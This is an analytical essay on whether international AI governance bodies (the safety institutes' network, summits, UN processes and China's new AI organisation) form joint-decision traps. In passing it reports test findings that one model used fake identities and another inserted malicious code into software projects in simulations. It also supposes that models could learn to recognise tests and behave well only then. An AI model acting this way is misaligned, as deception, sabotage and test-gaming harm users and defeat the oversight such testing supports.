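The most familiar case is a race in which two labs must each decide whether to test a model for three months or release it at once. Suppose each earns 3 if both test and 1 if neither does. If only one tests, it gets 0 and the other earns 4. Releasing at once earns more whatever the other lab does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both release and both end up with 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

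The labs race because no rule binds them, so a commitment that is hard to leave would help them. Members of a joint-decision trap already suffer from a rule that binds them, and such a commitment would make their problem worse. A race can also turn into a trap, as it did when the German Länder agreed on joint subsidies to end their competition for factories.

In a plain deadlock, talks fail and everyone carries on as before. The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, are an example. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, described the talks as slow and noted that states with a technological lead broadly opposed a ban. Without a treaty, any government could still forbid its own army to use such weapons.

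A free rider benefits from what others pay for. Scharpf suspected that countries such as Switzerland and Sweden did this in the 1970s, when they sold industrial goods to the European Community without joining it. A government would free-ride on AI safety testing if it closed its own testing office and relied on the UK AI Security Institute to find flaws. This could leave the world with too little testing, but it wouldn't prevent the UK from testing as much as it likes.

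Rival institutions are closer to the opposite of a trap, because members have too many alternatives. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States vetoed it in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the talks moved to the OECD, a larger organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The project began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with the United States as a member.

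Cihon and his co-authors call such moves forum shopping. They say it can rescue a blocked proposal, but a government can also use it to move an issue to a powerless body while appearing to act. They also say it favours powerful countries, as the United States led most of the successful cases they know of. In one of these cases, rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to a second organisation and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries.

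### Slow institutions, and the price of including everyone

Cihon and colleagues asked whether the world should have one central organisation for AI. They wrote before the first AI safety institute existed and don't use Scharpf's term, but one of their worries is very close to his. They warn that a central body that works badly without collapsing may become "a blockade against better efforts", and they call locking in a poor design "a fate worse than fragmentation".

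Part of the problem is that international agreements are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38%. The later round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties alone doesn't explain the delay. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Talks on new technologies tend to be especially hard when a few states have much more at stake, or know much more, than the rest, and both are true of AI.

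Slowness by itself isn't a trap. An eight-year delay does much less harm if governments can regulate models at home while they wait for a treaty than if they have promised to wait. Cihon and colleagues think that a central body's brittleness depends more on its design than on its being central. Regular renegotiation or rules that expire can keep it adaptable, but many separate bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same damage.

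They also describe a trade-off between breadth (many members) and depth (strict rules). Their example is the Paris Agreement of 2015. Negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a demanding climate treaty, so they wrote one with few legal obligations, which the president could join without Senate approval. Every other country got the weaker text too, and the United States later left anyway.

The five governments face the same choice. Suppose each tests only the labs in its own country, and A, the least willing, leaves the group. B is now the least willing and will accept up to 40 days, so the remaining four raise their testing period from 20 days to 40. A goes back to its preferred 10. If every country has two labs, the average testing period rises from 20 days to (8 × 40 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 34. But if eight of the ten labs are in A, the average falls to (2 × 40 + 8 × 10) / 10 = 16.

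Frontier AI looks more like the second case. Cihon and colleagues observe that the states that lead in AI are among those most likely to resist global regulation. A group without them could agree on strict rules quite easily, but the rules would miss most of the models that matter unless they applied to every model sold in the members' markets.

### What it would take to show that AI bodies are trapped

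The case that AI coordination is in a joint-decision trap needs six premises:

1. The bodies that coordinate AI safety can decide only what their members agree to.
2. In practice, one member or very few can stop a decision.
3. A blocked decision leaves the members with an outdated joint rule, or with no right to act alone.
4. Leaving the body would cost them more than they would gain.
5. The members share an aim, and bargaining gives them a worse result than they could reach.
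6. The members who could change the arrangement prefer to keep it.

The institutes' network, the summits and the company forum have no authority above their members, so it is easy to accept that their outcomes depend on the members' agreement. The other conditions for a joint-decision trap need evidence.

A weak declaration doesn't prove that anyone blocked a stronger one, since it may be what most governments wanted. Showing that a member used a veto would require earlier drafts, or negotiators' accounts, of a proposal that most members supported and one stopped. Similarly, members who have never proposed another decision rule may be attached to the present one, or they may think it doesn't matter.

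Showing that bargaining caused the harm is even harder, because Scharpf's benchmark would be a world government, which does not exist. It would be more practical to compare similar decisions that the same governments made under different rules, such as inside and outside the EU.

The premise that members can't act alone when a joint decision is blocked is the easiest to check, because it depends mostly on legal texts. Outside the EU, it looks false at present. The institutes' network imposes no duties and the summit declarations aren't binding, so a member that fails to get its way can still do as it likes at home. Without this premise, the argument fails even if all the others are true, and weak results would need another explanation, such as governments not wanting very much or a race between labs.

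### Free to leave, at a price

One reply is that a formal right to leave may be of little use if leaving means losing too much. Scharpf's list of possible traps includes communes of squatters in West Berlin who had legal use of their houses. They could have left at any time, but they had put so much work into rebuilding the houses that leaving would have been a great loss. Members of AI bodies could find it hard to leave for similar reasons. A lab that drops a common testing standard may lose customers who buy only from labs that follow it. An institute that leaves the network may lose early access to its partners' methods, and others may trust a government's word less after it leaves a safety agreement.

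The economist Hirschman (1970) gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a country can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). He warned that voice becomes much weaker when the most valuable members leave. If the institutes with the most skilled testers left the network, those that remained would lose the colleagues best able to improve it.

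In *The Transformation of Europe*, the legal scholar Weiler applies the idea to states. He gives little weight to lawyers' debates about whether a state had the right to leave the European Community. He argues that states stayed because their economies and politics were so entangled that leaving would have hurt them. That supports the objection, since you can learn little from the law on leaving about how much leaving would hurt a state.

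Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. Governments carry out only about one in ten threats to leave, and about half of those that leave later return. The two researchers also find that leaving damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner.

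These figures are consistent with the idea that leaving would hurt members, but also with most members being content. They cover only organisations with a treaty, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes the AI institutes' network and the summits. Looser bodies seem easier to leave. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful were formal intergovernmental organisations of which it was a member, and many of the others were forums, coalitions and funds.

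A threat to leave can also be a form of voice. In 2018, President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and stayed. Scharpf had seen Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher get their way in the European Community by similar means. He thought the threat would be less credible from countries known to be deeply attached to the Community, so members have less leverage within it the more they would lose by leaving.

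Sometimes the other members are better off when one leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that governments might not have agreed on a pandemic treaty if the United States had still been in the World Health Organization. That is speculation, as they more or less admit, and the treaty covers less of the world without the United States.

The objection is right that members can lose a lot by leaving, but this doesn't show that AI bodies are trapped. A member needs to leave only if membership stops it from doing what it wants. An institute that finds the network's guidance too weak can write stricter guidance and remain a member. Difficulty leaving creates a trap only when membership also imposes duties or bans acting alone.

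Even without a ban on stricter national rules, informal pressure might deter some governments from adopting them. Suppose the network recommends 20 days of testing and one government asks for 90. The labs can answer that they already meet the international standard, and the government's own trade ministry may agree with them. This is plausible, but showing it would require finding governments that gave up stricter plans because joint guidance existed.

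### Binding rules and the demand for a veto

Weiler distinguishes leaving altogether from "selective exit", in which a state remains a member but avoids the obligations it dislikes. The European Court of Justice closed off much of selective exit in the 1960s and early 1970s by ruling that people could rely on Community law in their national courts and that Community law overrode national law. After that, a government that ignored a European rule could lose a case to one of its own citizens in a national court.

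Weiler argues that governments responded by taking more control over how the Community made its rules. States are less willing to let others write a law the more firmly it binds them. He sees the same pattern in the United Nations, where the General Assembly can make recommendations by majority, but any of the five permanent members can veto the Security Council's binding decisions. The pattern also appears in treaties. States used to adopt a treaty's text unanimously and allow few reservations, which are a state's exceptions for itself. Under the newer practice, two-thirds of the states can adopt the text, but states can make reservations more easily.

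Weiler concedes that hard proof is difficult to find. He cites a 1975 British government report that explained how Community law applied directly in member countries, then immediately assured readers that each state could block decisions affecting its important interests. If Golub and Ovádek are right that the Community's majority rules were working as written in those years, his European case is weaker, because governments accepted binding law without the general veto they supposedly demanded in return.

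Later research reaches a similar conclusion, though. Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, argues that a veto and a right to leave can substitute for each other in protecting a member whose views differ from the majority's. The member can block an unwelcome change with a veto or escape it by leaving. By the time the EU adopted its exit clause, it made many decisions by qualified majority, and ten countries, most of them former communist states, had applied to join. Huysmans coded the positions of 94 delegates to the convention that drafted the clause in 2002 and 2003, and found more support for it among those from countries with unusual preferences. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, exit clauses are less common in the founding treaties of international organisations where members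 have vetoes.

This makes sense for each member, but it makes a body with vetoes more likely to lack an easy way out, and vetoes and difficult exit are two of the ingredients of a trap. Many trade treaties offer a middle course between obeying a rule and leaving, by letting a government temporarily suspend obligations that become too painful at home. Phelan, in *Safety Valves and Complete Exits in European Treaty Politics*, notes that the EU offers its members very little of this. In 1961, the Court ruled that Italy couldn't restrict pork imports on its own authority, however severe the crisis in its pig industry, and had to ask the European institutions first. Phelan thinks the lack of such safety valves makes complete exit more tempting, and he sees a link to Brexit.

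For AI, the danger may therefore come later. Governments have little reason to fight over how an advisory network makes decisions, because they can ignore the result. If the same governments negotiated a binding rule on testing, many of them would want a veto over it, just as leaving became harder. The rule's design would then matter a great deal. Unlike a permanent rule of exactly 20 days, a 20-day minimum that expired after five years would leave E free to test for longer and would bring A back to negotiations.

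## The network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes is a reasonable place to start applying the five questions because it is a permanent body with a stable membership. All ten institutes and offices that founded it in November 2024 are still members, and they share the fairly concrete aim of getting better at measuring what advanced AI can do.

### What the members promised one another

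The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes themselves, at a meeting in San Francisco, without a treaty between their governments. Their mission statement lists four kinds of work, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate": research, testing, guidance, and helping more countries take part. The members promised only what was "in line with our mandates", so each government still decides what its own institute may do. If one member refuses to share a test result, the others have no claim against it.

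The mission statement has no rules for voting, admitting members or leaving, and it sets up no secretariat. The 2025 announcement of the new name and the 2026 guidance don't add any of these, though the members may have unpublished working rules. As coordinator, the UK took on turning the members' discussions into guidance. This makes it a little like Scharpf's single proposer, but nothing suggests that it can overrule anyone.

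### Joint tests and shared guidance

Joint tests hardly need a decision rule, because an institute that thinks, for example, that fraud tests are a waste of time can leave them to the others. The network's report *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise in which the UK, Singapore and Japan led tests of AI agents, systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. Australia, Canada and the EU were among the other participants. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and aimed to find better shared methods rather than to approve or reject a product.

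Shared guidance does need agreement, and here the members seem to work by consensus. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The eight points are hard to object to. For instance, testers should know why they are running a test and should explain the main results in words a non-specialist can follow. The open questions are closer to real decisions, such as how much testers should reveal when a full account might help somebody reproduce a dangerous result. The members agreed that report templates are useful, but participants at their San Diego meeting, including company representatives, couldn't agree on how flexible the templates should be.

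Individual members then answered, under their own names, several of the questions that the ten couldn't settle jointly. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about things like datasets on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards, according to AISI. The French institute advised testers with little money to ask first what decision a test would inform and which results would change it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole applications rather than the models inside them. The Canadian post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, notes that the EU's AI Office contributed to the same series.

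The first best-practice document followed in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published under the network's new name, abbreviated NAAIMES, is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers from outside the lab. Suppose a tester wants to know how many of 100 chemistry questions a model can answer. The score depends partly on how she words the instructions, so she tries several versions. If she picks the wording that works best on those 100 questions and reports the score on the same 100, it will probably overstate the model's ability. The network's members suggest tuning the wording on 70 to 80% of the questions and reporting the score only on the rest, which the tester shouldn't look at beforehand.

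The document's scope is much narrower than the network's aims. It covers only existing tests that a computer can grade automatically. The members left out several kinds of test that are most directly relevant to danger: attempts to break through a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model makes people better at a task such as building a weapon. They also left out the interpretation of results, which they had named in 2024 as an example of the guidance they planned to write together.

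This could be a lowest common denominator. Governments can easily agree on how to count correct answers, but they have more reason to disagree about what a bad score means, especially when it belongs to one of their own labs. The explanation may also be innocent, since the members expected new evaluators to start with automated tests, pointed readers to existing guidance on agents, and have since chosen agents as their next subject. No member attached a reservation or dissent to the document, but that is little help in choosing between the explanations, because there would also be none if the members had cut the draft until nobody objected. Comparing earlier drafts would settle which explanation is right.

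The American institute's influence is easier to see. The members repeatedly refer readers to NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute. NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that the draft was open to public comment until the end of March. It noted in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of the American institute's work, and promised that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The guidance may therefore owe more to the member that had already written most of it than to the least willing member. That promise also sounds like bargaining in Scharpf's sense, although an agency has to justify its foreign meetings to its own government and may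 bargain less than it reports.

### The missing word "safety"

The network's members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, reasons too general to explain the choice of name. The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their own names, while the Canadian and Singaporean ones kept it.

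The new name reflects a change of emphasis. In 2024 the members described their purpose as understanding the risks of advanced AI and minimising harm, while in the July 2026 document they wrote about building trust and supporting "confident adoption". The renaming doesn't show that the members stopped working on dangers, since cybersecurity and fraud are also dangers. No public record explains how the members decided on the change, so it is unclear whether any government forced it on the others.

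If anything, the renaming counts slightly against the idea of a trap. Within thirteen months the members changed the network's name, its focus and its coordinator, whereas the governments that Scharpf studied spent decades failing to change arrangements they complained about. (It is only slight evidence, because a new name costs nobody very much.)

### The dispute over early access in autumn 2026

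In September 2026, one member of the network blocked another. The UK institute has tested leading labs' models before release, but only because the labs allowed it (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The US government had been taking more control over early access since the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose who got their most powerful models first, but in July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating this (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases.

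Anthropic then withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). In July the institute had reported that an earlier version, Mythos 5, used fake identities in a cybersecurity test, so an obvious suspicion was that the company wanted to avoid the institute's scrutiny. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave no reason and didn't connect the two events. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

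On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give new models to the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

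A senior official gave Politico a shorter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is a little hard to reconcile with the institute typically having tested models before release (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Perhaps American agencies had always tested models first and left the British enough time to do the same.

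The institute kept some access. By 29 September it had results for another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which slipped malicious code into software projects in 29.2% of the institute's simulations (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). But OpenAI may have provided that model before the request.

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the report, which said that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't responded to Reuters when it picked up the story, so the evidence for the reversal was one newspaper's report. Later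 events were consistent with that report. In December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), for which it had tested OpenAI's newest model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't normally switch off these safeguards, so OpenAI was presumably cooperating, whether or not the institute got the model before its release in November.

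The network played no visible part in this. The United States didn't need a vote or a veto in it, because the companies are American and have strong reasons to do what their government asks. Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The United States could have made the same request in September even if it had left the network in August. Even if the network had decided by majority and the other eight members had all sided with the UK against the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no duty to hand over a model.

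The dispute does show a limit on the members' freedom to act alone. The UK institute can write whatever guidance it likes, but it can't test an unreleased model without access to it. The UK lacked that access because of another government's power over the companies, not because of any rule of the network, so this isn't pre-emption. Parliament could also make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and the other institutes couldn't forbid it. The labs might then keep their best models out of the British market, which would be a serious loss.

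### Agreements between two members

Members also make agreements without the rest of the network. Two days after the reported reversal, the UK and Canada renewed a partnership first announced in May 2024, before the network existed. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will regularly exchange information about frontier models, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports. They will also work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of suitable security practices, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

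The agreement's terms are nearly as weak as the network's, with two close allies promising only to "explore" coordinated tests. If the network's promises were vague mainly because each of its ten members had a veto, an agreement between two of the most willing members should have been much firmer. One agreement can't prove the point, but it suggests that governments avoid firm commitments even when no other government is blocking them.

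### What binding recognition of tests would change

The network currently meets only some of the conditions of a joint-decision trap. It could plausibly meet the rest if its members signed a mutual recognition treaty, which would require each member to accept another's test of a model as if it were its own. This would appeal to labs, which could take one official test instead of ten, and to institutes with too few staff. No member appears to have proposed such a treaty. The recognition in the UK–Canada text is for security practices, and it isn't binding. The table compares the current network with what a mutual recognition treaty would probably create if members could change the treaty only unanimously.

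| Question | The network now | With binding recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Must nearly all agree? | Apparently, for joint guidance | Yes |
| Does an old joint rule stay in force? | Old guidance stays, but binds nobody | Yes, until all agree to change it |
| Is leaving costly? | Probably not very | Yes, because a leaver's tests no longer count abroad |
| Are members barred from acting alone? | No | Yes, they can't retest a model that has passed |
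| Do they miss a shared aim through bargaining? | Possibly, but the evidence is thin | Likely once their interests diverge |

Suppose each of the five imaginary governments from before now tests models for its own market for as long as it prefers, from A's 10 days to E's 90. If they agreed only to recognise one another's tests, every lab that could choose would go to A, and 10 days would become the standard everywhere. The other four would expect this and ask for a common minimum first. A might accept 20 days to spare its labs the longer tests abroad.

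Some years later, models have learned to recognise tests and behave well during them, so 20 days is no longer enough. The other four members want 60 days, but A refuses because its labs are happy with the present rule. E can't retest a model that has passed in A, and if E leaves the treaty, its labs have to take separate tests in four foreign markets. A treaty meant to save everyone work has left the five in a joint-decision trap.

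The European Community faced a similar risk after the *Cassis* ruling, but it soon had qualified majority voting for many common standards, so one reluctant government couldn't keep them low. A recognition treaty without such a rule would need another safeguard, such as a right to retest a model when there is new evidence of danger.

Such a treaty would also have changed the autumn dispute, in which the White House wanted American agencies to test new models first. With binding recognition, the UK institute would have had no right to retest those models, so the American test could have been the only one.

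## Summits, United Nations processes and the World AI Cooperation Organization

At the summits and the United Nations, governments including the United States and China try to agree on a text. They have much less in common than the ten members of the institutes' network, which want roughly the same thing. If the need for everyone's agreement is weakening what governments promise about AI safety, the effect should be easiest to find in these negotiations.

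### How diplomats get everyone to agree

Diplomats usually reach consensus by changing the wording. Suppose the imaginary club of ten governments drafts the sentence "Members will require labs to test every frontier model for thirty days before release", and one member objects. The drafters can change "require" to "encourage" and "thirty days" to "a suitable period", then add "where appropriate". All ten can agree to this version because no outsider could show that they had broken the promise. Readers can quickly judge such a text by looking for sentences in which governments name who will do what, and by when.

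Summit declarations work a little differently, since a government that dislikes the text can leave it unsigned. The host has to choose between a strict text and a long list of signers. Suppose each government *i* has a limit *m*ᵢ, the strictest text it would sign. The number of signatures for a text of strictness *s* is then

N(*s*) = the number of governments with *m*ᵢ ≥ *s*.

Suppose ten governments have limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 on how strict a text they will sign. A text of strictness 8 gets three signatures, while a text of strictness 2 gets nine. A host that wants many signatures will write a weak text, even though no government has a veto.

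### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The four summits so far look like this:

| Summit | Signers | Who stayed out | Firmest promise on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | Joint research on the risks of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China | Proposals on when a model's risks become severe, in time for the next summit |
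| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, United Kingdom | Nothing new |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | No leading AI power | Voluntary initiatives |

At Bletchley, the signers warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was an achievement, but the signers promised little beyond research and more meetings.

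The ministers in Seoul went further and set out to define thresholds, the levels of danger at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. A model might cross one by helping an untrained person make a chemical weapon. This is the closest the summit series has come to a specific promise with a date.

In Paris, the signers praised the earlier work on safety but adopted no thresholds. There is no public sign that anybody vetoed them. The new host had other priorities, such as access to AI and its effects on jobs, and the Seoul plan faded because nothing obliged the governments to finish it. This is nearly the reverse of the European farm policy, which survived for decades because nobody could change it.

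The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. So a host can also lose a signature by writing too weak a text, which the simple formula above doesn't allow for.

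The United States did sign in New Delhi, although its delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. Signing therefore can't have required it to concede much.

### Whether more signers meant weaker promises

At first sight, the summits' promises got weaker as more signers joined. The promises became firmer between Bletchley and Seoul, when the list of signers got slightly shorter. They became vaguer between the Seoul ministers' statement and New Delhi, when the list roughly tripled, from 28 to 88.

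But four summits are a small sample, and the hosts and the size of the meetings also changed. The British government called its meeting a safety summit, the French an action summit and the Indian an impact summit. Alanoca and Okolo describe the last two as a clear move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. Attendance grew from about 100 participants at Bletchley to over 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. A meeting of that size is partly a trade fair, and its host may care more about investors than about thresholds.

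*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how American policy also changed. The first Trump administration endorsed AI principles at the OECD and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also called worry about existential risk an "ideological fixation". A government that doesn't believe in the danger will resist strict promises whether the group has five members or ninety.

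The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security offers a rough check, because France was again the host but the list of signers was short. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries, France and Canada among them, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. If long lists were the main reason for weak texts, six willing governments should have managed something firmer. (The companies may have held them back, of course, since each of those had limits of its own.)

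On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, issued a consensus statement on new technologies. They included the ministers of China, India, Japan and Britain. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the start of the Trump administration's answer to China's new organisation in Shanghai. It lists the subjects as pro-innovation policy, training for workers, intellectual property, standards, and investment in the supply chains behind AI, but not safety. The United States and China can evidently agree on a text about things they already want to do, much as European governments found it easy to agree on product standards.

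The length of the list probably mattered somewhat, but the aims of the hosts and of the American government explain the record at least as well. A different decision rule wouldn't have changed those aims.

### How the UN created its panel, and a vote that the United States lost

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue grew out of a September 2024 report by an advisory body. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations, and the General Assembly approved the panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. CSIS calls the outcome a "minimum common denominator". Governments had left out military AI, which they prefer to discuss elsewhere.

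They also disagreed about who should choose the panel. Many Western governments wanted independent experts selected on merit, while many developing countries insisted that states should have a say. Under the compromise, anyone could apply, the Secretary-General picked 40 names, with no more than two from any one country, and the General Assembly then had to appoint them.

The United States objected at that last step, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and voting against the list in February 2026. Paraguay also voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 117 states voted in favour. The Assembly counts only votes for and against, so the list passed with 117 of 119 votes, or 98%. The two-thirds majority that the UN Charter requires for important questions would have needed only 80. The panel includes two American researchers.

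The United States had no veto. The other states preferred consensus, but when the United States, one of the most powerful members, objected, they voted. Scharpf expected joint-decision traps to be clearest where parties that fail to agree cannot fall back on a majority vote, as they can in the General Assembly.

The vote gave the other countries a panel but no power over American companies. According to Brookings, the panel estimated in its first report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If all the other UN members agreed on strict rules for the machines on their own soil, the rules would cover about 10% of that computing power, or about 25% if China joined. A majority could reach further by regulating what companies sell in its markets, but each government would have to do that through its own laws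 because an Assembly resolution can't.

This also casts doubt on the idea that the UN process would have been stronger without consensus. If a majority had pushed through a panel with the right to inspect labs, the United States could have refused to let the inspectors in. The panel would then have had a broader mandate but probably less cooperation.

### The first Global Dialogue

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Assembly had asked the chairs for a summary, so governments had no declaration to negotiate. The United States had skipped the launch event in New York the previous September, but it sent an adviser to Geneva who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

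Six months of consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get computers, skills and AI services. Most other groups, such as researchers and companies, put safety first.

If most governments care more about access to AI than about its dangers, a UN text mainly about access is what they wanted, and nobody needed to block stronger safety language. That ranking doesn't show that they care little about safety, because a government can rank safety second and still want a good deal of it. But blaming the decision rule for weak safety language requires evidence that some governments wanted more and gave way.

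The panel presented its first report at the meeting. Its members wrote that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. They warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act. The two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

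The most concrete idea to come out of Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested reaching "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, lists what that might require: shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. At present, one regulator might file a chatbot's dangerous medical advice as a safety incident and another as a consumer complaint, so nobody could add up the cases. Governments could fix that without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Chatham House also says the approach can't bind the United States or China, and sees coalitions of willing governments as a way to prevent gridlock.

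The Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, as participants at a Brookings discussion noted, whereas the panel has a three-year mandate. If governments can't agree to continue the Dialogue, the meetings stop. In Scharpf's cases, by contrast, the old policy and its funding continued when the parties failed to agree. Supporters of the Dialogue need a new decision, but they could pass it by majority if the United States objected again, so the need for renewal doesn't give any government a veto.

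### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and secured a signed agreement within a year. Unlike the summits, it is a formal body with a treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

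The 29 countries that signed on 16 July 2026 include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to a Reuters story cited in Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July, among them Iran, Vietnam, Togo, Sudan and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These lists contain at least thirteen African countries, although some participants in the Brookings discussion remarked that few had joined. The participants were right that no Western power has joined. By November there were 38 founding members, a Chinese spokesman told Xinhua's reporters 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

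China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and China was the first member to ratify it. The organisation was still being set up then, so it has no record of decisions.

Its rules would be the next best evidence, but the text of the agreement doesn't appear to be public. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, Xinhua's 孙 and 周 (2026) wrote in July that the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision procedure and membership. They didn't report whether members decide by consensus or by vote, how a member can leave, or how many must agree to an amendment. They did report that joining won't affect a country's cooperation with others or put "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. The first assurance is encouraging if true, but the value of the second depends on who decides which limits are necessary.

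If the agreement did not cover these points, general treaty law would offer some guidance. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give twelve months' notice. Most founding treaties have their own rules, though, and this one may differ from the Convention on every point.

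The organisation's planned work is mostly practical. Xinhua's reporters list help for developing countries first, then matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and then support for the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards. Harmonising standards is the most likely of the organisation's possible activities to constrain its members one day.

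In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping calls the founding of the new body a milestone in the history of AI, while participants in the Brookings discussion thought it was more about optics than clear commitments. Both could prove right, since an organisation with a building, a staff and a treaty can acquire commitments later.

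### The five questions

| Question | Summits | UN panel and Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must nearly all agree? | No, the others can sign without an objector | No, a majority can decide | Not known |
| Does an old joint rule stay in force? | Old declarations stand but bind nobody | No rules, only mandates that run out | No rules yet |
| Is leaving costly? | No | Leaving the UN would be, but ignoring the panel isn't | Not known, probably not yet |
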